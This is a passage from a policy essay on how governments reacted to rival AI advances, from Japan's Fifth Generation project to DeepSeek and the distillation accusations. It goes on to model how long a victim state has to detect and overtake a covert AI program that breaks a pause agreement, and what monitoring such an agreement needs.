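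Japan's announcement of its Fifth Generation project caused alarm abroad. In a June 1992 New York Times article, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the reporter recalled American fears that Japan would leapfrog the US computer industry. Four programs in the United States and Europe followed within about two and a half years of the announcement.

| Program | Who paid | Cost |
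|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | Japanese government | $400 million |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), from 1982 | American companies | $50–100 million a year, as projected in 1984 |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993 | US Defense Department | About $1 billion |
| Alvey Programme, five years from 1983 | British government and companies | About £350 million |
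| ESPRIT, first phase, 1984–1988 | European Community and companies | About 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro), or a little over $1 billion |

The Japanese figure comes from the Times article, and the MCC figure comes from Multinational Monitor (1984). Japan spent an average of $40 million a year, so MCC alone expected to outspend the project its founders feared. Strategic Computing and the first phase of ESPRIT each cost more than twice as much as the whole Japanese effort.

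It is less certain how much of this money was a response to Japan. *Project START*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes MCC, ESPRIT and Alvey as answers to "Japan's challenge". The Times reporter, more cautiously, wrote that the Pentagon's program began "in part" to meet that challenge. The armed services had their own reasons to want tanks that could navigate by themselves. MCC grew out of a wider dispute over trade in electronics. Its main promoter, the computer executive William Norris, also unsuccessfully proposed banning Japanese graduate students from American universities.

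Some people who wanted more research money were grateful for Japan's projects. "The Japanese may have done a great service," according to an American policy paper from the 1980s that the Nautilus Institute (2012) released, because their projects had focused attention on the need for faster progress in computing. The alarm helped people who already had proposals, as it had helped the American scientists who lobbied after Sputnik.

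The Japanese project missed many of its goals. In 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, because Japan's computer makers had little use for it. The project had kept to its plan for ten years while the industry moved in a different direction. It did train hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

The responses did not produce thinking machines either. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded an experimental vehicle that could follow a test road, but it ended the project in the late 1980s and moved money toward faster general-purpose computers. MCC closed in 2000 without giving its members a lasting lead over Japan.

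The European programs had a clearer effect, which was to change how people did research. Philip Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that European companies and universities had previously had very little contact, even within one country. Government delegations came home from the Tokyo conference convinced that Japan organized industrial research better, and joint projects between companies and universities then became the standard in Europe. Treleaven was writing an evaluation for the Japanese project, whose leaders had good reason to welcome evidence of its influence abroad. But ESPRIT continued until 1998, long after the fear of Japan had faded.

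The episode resembles the missile gap more than Sputnik, because Western governments and companies reacted to a goal that the rival announced but never reached. They also responded more slowly than the United States did after Sputnik's launch in 1957, when Congress passed laws creating NASA and funding education within a year.

### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the best human player. On July 20, 2017, China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set targets for 2020 and 2025 and called for China to become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made the text available in English within two weeks.

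The claim that the Go matches caused the plan goes back to two professors who had advised the Chinese government and spoke anonymously to The New York Times. According to Quartz, they said the defeats had played a role in the plan's ambitions. An article posted by the think tank CNAS (2017) relied on the same two interviews when it called AlphaGo a possible second Sputnik. The claim is therefore well known but thinly documented, though the professors were in a position to know.

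Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's Chinese operations, points out that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's last game. That makes Ke Jie's defeat an unlikely cause. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), written by analysts who had translated the plan, describes it as covering almost every field of science policy, with passages included to placate different parts of a bureaucracy that works by consensus. The paper also notes that drafting such a document takes real political capital. Officials could hardly have started in late May and finished by July.

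There is other evidence that the work was already under way. When the plan came out, Laskai called it "much-anticipated" in *Beijing's AI Strategy*. Four government bodies had issued a three-year plan for AI in May 2016, a year before Ke Jie played. Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily in AI "well before the government set targets", according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018).

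Creemers and his colleagues attribute the plan mainly to domestic needs and bureaucratic interests. Chinese leaders wanted AI to help with crowded cities, unaccountable officials and the cost of health care for an aging population. The Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence, and the plan gave the ministry a new office and tied AI to nearly all of its other programs. Creemers contrasts the plan's many aims with the single, simple goal of the American moon landing.

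AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol is more likely to have prompted China's 2017 AI plan than its match against Ke Jie, because the earlier match left sixteen months for drafting. It probably made AI a higher priority in a planning system that would have produced some AI plan anyway. Sputnik similarly raised the priority of an education plan that Eisenhower's officials had already drawn up.

The plan's effect on investment is just as hard to isolate. Lee writes that Chinese investors answered the government's call and supplied 48 percent of the world's venture funding for AI companies in 2017, more than American investors did. But the government released the plan less than six months before the end of that year, so many of those deals must have preceded it.

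### The American reaction to the Chinese plan

American fears of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 AI plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had asked for considerably more, including a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, which affected the competition far more than an extra billion dollars for the Pentagon.

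Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argues that technology companies exaggerated the AI race with China because doing so served their interests. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work), and that OpenAI needed billions in public funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the Chinese government's interest in AI as practical and economic. The government has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's compute in one place, which a state project to build artificial general intelligence would need.

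From 2017 to 2022, the United States was again reacting to a rival's published ambition, and the people who described that ambition to Washington often wanted contracts or lighter regulation. The Chinese threat was not imaginary, however, as Chinese companies later built very strong models.

### DeepSeek and the first alarm

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and let anyone download it. R1 solved problems by reasoning in steps and roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best released model of that kind. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

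DeepSeek's advance frightened Washington, but it also seemed to weaken the case for spending more. DeepSeek had reported spending only $5.6 million on the final training of V3, the model on which it built R1, so investors who sold Nvidia shares were betting that AI would need fewer chips. Sputnik, by contrast, had suggested to the public in 1957 that the United States needed larger rockets.

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 was released. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the new model proved Trump right, because the order had held American companies back. Sacks used the rival's success to argue for deregulation, which could speed up private work but involved no new public effort.

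### Public money and the Genesis Mission

A few months after R1, the administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 56 percent and the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, by nearly 40 percent. Congress rejected most of these cuts. For fiscal 2026 it gave the NSF about $8.75 billion, some 3 percent less than the year before, and slightly increased the budget for health research. Federal science got nothing like the increase that followed Sputnik. In July 2026, Democrats on the House science committee again objected to proposed NSF cuts, according to IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026).

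The closest thing to a new public program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, ten months after R1. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research by using AI. By July 2026, more than fifteen agencies had committed over $5 billion. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) counted 278 projects at that point. In October, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (Department of Energy, 2026) put the first-year total at 297.

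Officials justified the spending by pointing to China. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, said that the Chinese Communist Party had made AI a national priority and was "spending accordingly". A White House report that month warned that China had matched the United States in research spending, which the Soviet Union never did. But according to *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists* (Chow, 2026), the administration planned to reallocate money within an existing federal research budget of about $200 billion a year, moving it from universities to individual scientists and AI projects.

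If agencies would have spent the $5 billion on other research anyway, the Genesis Mission changes priorities without enlarging the national effort. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. Even if all the money were new and agencies spent it in one year, it would add only 2.5 percent to the federal research budget. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, thought the administration was helping China by damaging American research as a whole. She cited falling graduate admissions and uncertainty over grants.

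The mission is also a poor test of whether alarm leads a government to build stronger AI. Most of its projects apply AI to energy, physics, medicine and other sciences, and the race that DeepSeek joined is mainly between companies.

### Private data centers

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023, $250 billion in 2024 and $400 billion in 2025, and most of the increase was for AI. The increase in a single year was far larger than the government's funding for the Genesis Mission.

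Spending rose by about two-thirds in the year before R1 and by a similar proportion in the year after it, so the series offers little evidence that DeepSeek caused the growth. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers, on January 21, 2025, before the markets reacted to R1. Fear of China may have helped companies get permits, power and lighter regulation, but they would have built quickly anyway to compete with one another.

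DeepSeek's advance may have kept companies from cutting their spending on AI. Executives could have canceled orders if they had accepted that a leading model cost $5.6 million. Instead, they argued that cheaper AI would be used more and so require more computing in total. No one can measure how much they would have cut if they had worried less about losing to China.

### Chip controls that moved both ways

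After R1, the Trump administration at first tightened the controls on chips. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules. It reversed that decision in the summer, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200 as well. Officials granted licenses in May 2026, but Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the second quarter.

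The two camps in Washington disagreed about how to respond to China. Sacks and Nvidia argued that American influence grows when the world, including China, depends on American chips. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer said during Xi's state visit in September 2026 that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". The White House replied that its export controls were the most rigorous in modern history, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

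Policy became stricter again that autumn, mostly for reasons other than DeepSeek. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes a new rule of November 16 as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three bills to the annual defense act. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out the terms:

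- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips in Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track where advanced chips end up.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same.

Congress had not yet passed the defense act in early December. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from it. Almost two years after R1, the strongest legislative response was still a bill, even though a House committee had passed one version of the tracking requirement 42 to 0.

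### Why 2025 was not 1957

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, compared the American responses to Sputnik and DeepSeek in Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*. He wrote that the United States invested in science and welcomed foreign talent after Sputnik, but attacked its universities, raised tariffs and drove foreign scientists away after DeepSeek. He asked why the country had "responded so differently to similar challenges", but did not offer an answer.

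Tabarrok suggests that the retreat partly continued older trends, since the federal government had long given defense and welfare priority over innovation. He also notes that large technology companies spend more than $200 billion a year on research, which might partly make up for public cuts. This private funding is probably the most important difference from 1957, when almost nobody but the government would pay for a rocket to orbit. In 2025 companies were already paying for AI, so a government could leave the response to them and still expect the country to compete.

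That explains why Washington didn't buy data centers, but not why it tried to cut basic research, which companies do little of. Domestic politics better explains the attempted cuts. The scientists who advised Eisenhower had programs ready, and he listened to them. In 2025 the people closest to the White House came from technology companies and investment firms, and they wanted deregulation, faster permits and export policies that suited their business. The White House regarded universities as opponents, so alarm about China strengthened other groups' requests instead.

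In 2025 the United States also had the cheaper option of restricting its rival's supply of chips. China depended on chips that American companies designed and allies helped to make, whereas refusing to sell parts to the Soviet Union could not have stopped its rocket program. Such restrictions cost the treasury very little. They mainly hurt exporters, who therefore resist them, which may be one reason the controls kept changing.

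Finally, R1, a free chatbot, was less frightening than Sputnik, a satellite that passed overhead every ninety minutes. R1 showed that China was closer than most Americans had thought, but American companies still had the best models. Tabarrok also made his comparison when the American response was at its lowest point, before Congress rejected most of the cuts and before the Genesis Mission existed. Those later events narrow the contrast with 1957, but it remains large.

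### The distillation accusations

Sputnik, AlphaGo and R1 were public successes, but in September 2026 the US government accused Chinese companies of catching up in secret. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing systems.

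The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that these companies had made millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024 and collected billions of tokens (short pieces of text). The companies allegedly used gray-market intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around bans on Chinese users, and software that switched routes when a provider blocked one. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

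They also wrote that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training cost was misleading because it left out the cost of data taken from American models. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, notes that markets had concluded from this figure that a leading model could be cheap. If the agencies are right, the alarm of January 2025 was partly a reaction to an advance that looked more independent than it was.

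The evidence can be disputed in some of the same ways as the Cold War accusations. The advisory lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were not released until August and September 2025. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, but not for the R1 that caused the alarm. An accused government can exploit this kind of error, even though it doesn't refute the general charge, which rests on activity at several companies.

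American officials privately raised the distillation of American models at talks in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Their Chinese counterparts called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the government encouraged distillation in general but did not tell companies to copy American models.

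People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. One US official said Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The answer would affect the choice of response, because blocking access to American models helps much less if the progress comes mainly from Chinese engineers' own skill.

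### What followed the advisory

The quickest reaction came from a company. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic made its models' reasoning harder for users to extract, banned tens of thousands of accounts and began to charge for some suspicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. By Anthropic's own figures, these defenses cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent. The company accepted some lost revenue and inconvenience to legitimate customers.

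The government did less. By mid-October it had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms, or adopted a new policy aimed at distillation. Members of Congress introduced a bill to bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defense act included a similar ban for the Defense Department that also covered models derived from Chinese ones. Trump and Xi still held their meetings in September and November.

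No new research program or crash effort followed the accusation. One reason may be that mobilization is a poor answer to copying. If American companies spend more and build a stronger model, they also give rivals a better model to copy, unless they first prevent the copying. Defensive measures were therefore a sensible first step rather than a sign of indifference.

The government was also unusually willing to publish. It had less need to protect its sources, because much of the evidence would have been in American companies' records of who had used their models. The United States would have no such records of a covert training run in a Chinese data center.

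### No agreement to break

None of these rivals had promised to limit its work on AI. Japan, DeepMind and DeepSeek announced their work. The companies accused of distillation may have broken contracts with American firms, but their conduct violated no commitment by the Chinese government. The cases therefore give no direct evidence of how people react when a rival breaks a promise about AI.

The responding countries had not paused AI development. American companies were already expanding about as fast as they could obtain chips and power in 2025, so even a badly frightened government would have struggled to add much quickly. A victim state that had kept an agreement might have idle chips and engineers to put back to work. It could then expand much more than any country in the record so far, though part of that expansion would only restore what it had before. It would also start further behind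 than the United States did in January 2025.

The cases are more useful as evidence of the form a response takes. After an alarm over AI, American money has come mostly from companies and has followed existing commercial plans. The government has turned to restrictions and deregulation before large public programs. A cheater should therefore expect the United States to tighten chip controls early on. If those controls were already in force, the threat of them would add little deterrence, and the United States would have to rely more on what it could build.

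## When a surge can overtake a head start

A larger effort helps the victim state only if it produces results before the cheater's lead becomes decisive. How large the effort must be depends mostly on how fast the covert project ran, how long it ran before the victim responded, and how fast the cheater can move once the project is exposed. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers and is not taken from a published source.

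### A race in standard months

Call the work that a normal full-speed program does in a month a standard month. A covert project at half of normal speed takes two calendar months to do one standard month of work. Now let

- *W* be the distance to the decisive threshold when both sides stop work, in standard months;
- *s* be the speed of the covert project, as a fraction of normal speed;
- *D* be the detection delay and *R* the response delay, in calendar months;
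- *r* be the cheater's speed after exposure;
- *m* be the victim state's surge multiplier.

The cheater's head start is

*H* = *s* × (*D* + *R*)

When the victim state resumes work, it has *W* standard months to go and the cheater has *W* − *H*. The victim state arrives first if

*W* / *m* < (*W* − *H*) / *r*

or, solving for the multiplier, if *m* is greater than *r* × *W* / (*W* − *H*).

Suppose both sides start 18 standard months from the threshold. The covert project runs at 0.3 times normal speed, detection takes 12 months, and the response takes another 3. The cheater's head start is then 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 standard months, which leaves it 13.5 standard months from the threshold.

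If the cheater then stops hiding its work and continues at normal speed, it reaches the threshold in 13.5 months. The victim state has to do 18 standard months of work in less time than that, so it needs a multiplier above 1.33. At normal speed, it would reach the threshold 4.5 months after the cheater. Iklé's cheater expected to neither gain nor lose if caught, but this one still gains unless the victim state mobilizes.

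If the cheater stays at 0.3 of normal speed, it needs another 45 months. The victim state can then win with any multiplier above 0.4, so it doesn't need to restore its whole program.

The head start is the same in both cases, but the required effort differs by more than a factor of three. A cheater might stay slow because its government still denies the violation and must keep hiding the work, or because export controls stop it from buying more chips. It might also speed up almost at once. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies devices on AI chips that would either report how the chips are used or block forbidden uses. It points out that an agreement that only verifies use leaves both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could redirect to forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed. Having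 those chips would shorten the victim state's response delay, but it would also let the cheater race openly.

The victim state can trail for most of the race and still win. With a multiplier of 1.5 against a cheater at normal speed, it takes nine months to draw level and reaches the threshold after twelve, six weeks before the cheater.

### What the multiplier costs in compute

A surge multiplier of 1.33 means progress a third faster than normal, which takes more than a third more compute if returns diminish. A common assumption is square-root returns, where four times the research compute only doubles the speed, so the required compute is the square of the multiplier. A multiplier of 1.33 then takes about 1.8 times the normal program's research compute, and a covert project at 0.3 of normal speed needs 9 percent of it.

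Square-root returns may overstate how fast small projects progress. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a company with a tenth of its research compute would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. The square-root rule gives a slowdown of 3.2 times, just below that range.

The analysis cuts a company's compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for final training runs, all by the same proportion. Progress at first falls tenfold. It then partly recovers, because the company keeps finding better software and so gets more out of each calculation. The recovery is incomplete because, with less compute, the company also finds those improvements more slowly. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

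If the sixfold estimate is right, a project with 9 percent of normal compute runs at about 0.15 times normal speed instead of 0.3. This shrinks the head start in the example to 2.3 standard months and the required multiplier to 1.15. Steeper returns also mean the surge needs fewer chips, since each one adds more speed. If increases in compute follow the same relationship as cuts, which the analysis did not test, the victim state needs only about 1.2 times its normal research compute.

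*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead models the growth of time horizons as proportional to the growth of compute. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Progress therefore depends on how fast a developer adds computing power rather than how much it has. Taken literally, this means that a covert project with a fixed stock of hidden chips would eventually stop improving. But a victim state that bought a lot of chips once would get only a temporary boost, and would have to keep adding more to sustain faster progress.

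### Later detection

The required multiplier rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the detection delay grows. The table keeps the other numbers from the example and uses square-root returns.

| Detection delay | Head start, in standard months | Multiplier needed if the cheater races at normal speed | Research compute needed, relative to normal | Multiplier needed if the cheater stays at 0.3 |
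|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.7 | 1.18 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 12 months | 4.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 0.40 |
| 24 months | 8.1 | 1.82 | 3.3 | 0.55 |
| 36 months | 11.7 | 2.86 | 8.2 | 0.86 |
| 48 months | 15.3 | 6.67 | 44 | 2.00 |
| 57 months | 18.0 | None is enough | None is enough | None is enough |

The compute the victim state needs to overtake the cheater nearly doubles if it detects the project after two years instead of one. Between the third and fourth years the requirement grows more than fivefold, and after 57 months the cheater reaches the threshold just as the victim state resumes work. If the cheater stays slow, the victim state can detect the project much later and still overtake it. Returning to normal speed is enough if detection comes within about 39 months.

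While the cheater keeps hiding, a month of response delay adds as much to its head start as a month of detection delay. If the cheater starts racing openly on the day of detection, each month of response delay adds a full standard month instead of 0.3. In the example, the head start then grows to 6.6 standard months and the required multiplier rises to 1.58, which takes 2.5 times normal compute.

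Distance from the threshold matters just as much. If both sides stopped 9 standard months away instead of 18, the same head start of 4.5 would be half the remaining distance, and the victim state would have to double its speed. If they stopped 36 away, it would need to work only 14 percent faster than normal. Quick detection is therefore much more important for an agreement that halts work close to the threshold than for one that halts it early.

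### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that both sides start level. If the victim state was instead 6 standard months ahead when work stopped, it has 12 months left against the cheater's 13.5, and a multiplier of 0.89 is enough. If it was 6 months behind, it has 24 months left and needs a multiplier of 1.78, which takes about 3.2 times normal compute.

The surge in the calculation also starts at full strength. After Sputnik, employment at NASA's contractors took years to peak, and an AI program would also need time to install chips and find power for them. Suppose the victim state works at normal speed for its first six months. It then has 7.5 months to do the remaining 12 standard months of work, so it needs a multiplier of 1.6. The delay raises the compute it eventually needs from 1.8 to 2.6 times normal.

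AI that speeds up AI research is harder to handle. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, think there is about a 60 percent chance that AI systems improving their own software would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. If better AI speeds up both sides' research in the same proportion, the finishing order stays the same, because a standard month is whatever a normal program achieves in a month at that stage. But the speedup makes a given lead more dangerous, since at three times the recent pace, a lead of 4.5 months amounts to more than a year of progress at today's pace.

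The proportions could also change over time. A covert project with few chips might develop an excellent AI researcher but be unable to run many copies of it. If the victim state had also developed such a system, it could run far more copies, which would give it an advantage.

A real victim state would also not know most of these numbers. It might discover a data center without learning how long the center had been running or what it had produced, and then choose a multiplier to match its worst guess, as British planners did with battleships in 1909. It would have to guess whether there is a decisive threshold and, if so, where it is.

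The largest omission is that the two sides learn from each other. A cheater that is behind can copy the victim state, and a victim state that falls behind might copy the cheater.

### Gan's response window

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a race in which one country learns from the other. Gan calls the two countries only the leader and the follower, though they could be the United States and China. The follower starts six months behind. Both stop improving their AI under an agreement, and then the follower secretly starts again. In this case the victim state is ahead of the cheater.

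Gan's race begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader finishes in 18 months. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3, because better AI makes research faster.

The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Lawfare gives a familiar example of diffusion. Google published its transformer design for AI models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used the design to overtake it. In Gan's equation, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap every month:

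follower's speed = own research + *δ* × gap

Here *δ* (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower has less to learn as the gap narrows, so it slows down as it approaches a leader that has stopped.

A version with constant research speeds shows the effect. Let the follower begin 6 standard months behind and move at normal speed, with about 80 percent of its progress coming from diffusion. When it has closed half the gap, diffusion has also halved, and the follower's speed is down to 0.6. Just before it draws level it has only its own research left, and it moves at 0.2. It takes 12 months to close a gap of 6. In general the catch-up time is

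*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. In this example *u* is about 3.9 and *δ* about 0.13.

Gan inferred the 80 percent from a lead of 4 to 8 months and a catch-up time of about 12 months, but nobody has measured it. Both inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A lead of 4 months gives a diffusion share of 94 percent, and a lead of 8 months gives 58 percent. The full model, in which research accelerates, uses 81 percent.

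The response window is the time the leader has to act before the follower passes it. Detection delay and response delay together have to be shorter than the catch-up time, unless the pause is due to end before then. In the earlier example they added up to 15 months, so here the follower would pass the leader three months before the leader restarted.

### Why the window shrinks

The agreement in Gan's model stops capability research but not chip production. Compute doubles every six months, and research capacity, which grows with the square root of compute, doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips to cheat with, while the leader's AI has not improved.

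The catch-up time is 12 months if the follower starts cheating on the agreement's first day. It falls to 8.61 months if the follower complies for a year first, and to 5.74 months if it complies for two. Inspectors who compared the two countries' best AI systems would see no change over those years. A detection system that always finds cheating within ten months would be good enough at the start, but after a year of compliance it might not find the violation until the follower was already ahead.

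Diffusion slows this decline, because having more chips doesn't help the follower learn faster from a stationary leader. After two years the window is 48 percent of its original length, whereas it would be 28 percent if the follower relied entirely on its own research.

The same thing happens in the model with standard months. Suppose normal speed doubles during the first year of an agreement, and the covert project keeps the same share of the growing stock of compute. If the project starts at the end of that year, it runs at 0.6 of the original normal speed instead of 0.3. Even without further growth, 15 months of delay gives it a head start of 9 standard months instead of 4.5. The victim state then needs a multiplier of 2 instead of 1.33, and that multiplier applies to the doubled normal speed.

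Slowing the growth of compute would extend the window in which Gan's agreement works, and stopping that growth would keep the window from closing. If compute instead doubled every three months rather than six, the last date at which the agreement still works would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Governments could also lengthen the window by reducing what the follower learns from the leader. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time at the start from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3. On these numbers, keeping research secret lengthens the catch-up time more than restricting chips does, although Gan does not compare the cost or feasibility of the two.

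### How much monitoring the agreement needs

Month 18.9 comes from a game in which each country chooses between pausing and advancing. The payoffs are:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 |

The payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling the technology and the cost of development. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if both countries pause and 40 percent if both race. If monitors find the cheating within the response window, the victim state restarts development and both countries get a payoff of 1.0, the same as in an open race.

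A country tempted to cheat has a certain payoff of 2.5 if it complies. If it cheats, its payoff is 3.2 if it wins outright and 1.0 if it is caught in time and has to race. It complies if its chance of getting caught in time is at least 32 percent. This threshold is fairly low because the cheater would lose 1.5 in a race but gain only 0.7 by winning outright.

A shorter window makes even a 32 percent chance of a finding within it harder to achieve. Findings in the model arrive at random at a steady average rate. For deterrence, that rate, in findings per month, must be at least 0.383 divided by the length of the window in months. This means an average of at least one finding every 31 months for a 12-month window, and one every 15 months for a 5.74-month window.

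Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race. Gan sets the loss from monitoring so that this limit allows at most one finding every 18 months. The monitoring condition is that the least monitoring that deters both countries stays within this limit. With these inputs, it holds as long as the window is at least 6.89 months.

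| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Payoff after paying for enough monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of a pause that Gan sets at 36 months. Monitors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would agree to pay for the monitoring. Each month of delay before the victim state restarts brings the date forward by about four months, to month 14.8 with a one-month delay and month 10.9 with a two-month delay. Halving the price of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. These dates are hard to reconcile with Plan A, the AI Futures Project's own plan for a US–China agreement, which includes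 a five-year pause. Its negotiators would need much cheaper monitoring or some other way to slow the window's decline.

The inputs are illustrative, as Gan says repeatedly. No evidence guides the values that governments place on survival and control, and the price of monitoring is invented. The window shrinks as compute grows whatever those values are, but the date depends on all of them. The game also assumes that every finding is true and public, whereas the truth about the Sverdlovsk outbreak took thirteen years to become public.

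Deterrence is also a lower standard than safety. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require monitors to make a finding every five months on average, which would cost more than three times what either country would pay.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

The 12-month window depends on the follower being weak on its own. In Gan's baseline, the follower's own research is as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. A stronger follower relies less on diffusion and slows down less near the end.

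| Follower, six months behind | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Last month the agreement works |
|---|---|---|
| 81 percent of initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61 percent from diffusion | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41 percent from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Keeps pace through its own research alone | 6.0 | Never |
| Has as much compute as the leader, no diffusion | 4.4 | Never |

Deterring a follower that has as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the baseline follower. An agreement with such a follower becomes possible only if monitoring gets cheaper. At half the price, the necessary window falls to 3.45 months, less than the 4.4 months available.

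If the two countries have equal capability, catching up is no longer a useful test, because any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. Gan instead asks how large a lead would settle the contest. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible at the baseline price. If it takes twelve months of progress, the agreement works until month 12.4. If the cheater has to complete the whole 18-month race, it works until month 22.8. Whether an agreement between equals can work, and for how long, therefore depends mostly on the size of the decisive lead, as it does in the model with standard months.

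The leader could cheat too, and most of Gan's analysis assumes the follower would then have 12 months to respond. If this window also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the leader's temptation to cheat, rather than the follower's, ends the agreement at month 12.4.

### An overtaken leader can still finish first

A leader that falls behind can still win the race. Gan considers a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out the entire 36-month pause. The follower passes the leader after a year and stays ahead for two more years, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6.

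Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to learn from. Its own research runs at only 0.131 of the leader's pace at the same level of capability, and by Gan's equations it would not finish alone until about month 48. The leader's stock of compute has kept growing. After three years the leader's research capacity has doubled three times, so a race that would have taken 18 months takes about 3.6 months.

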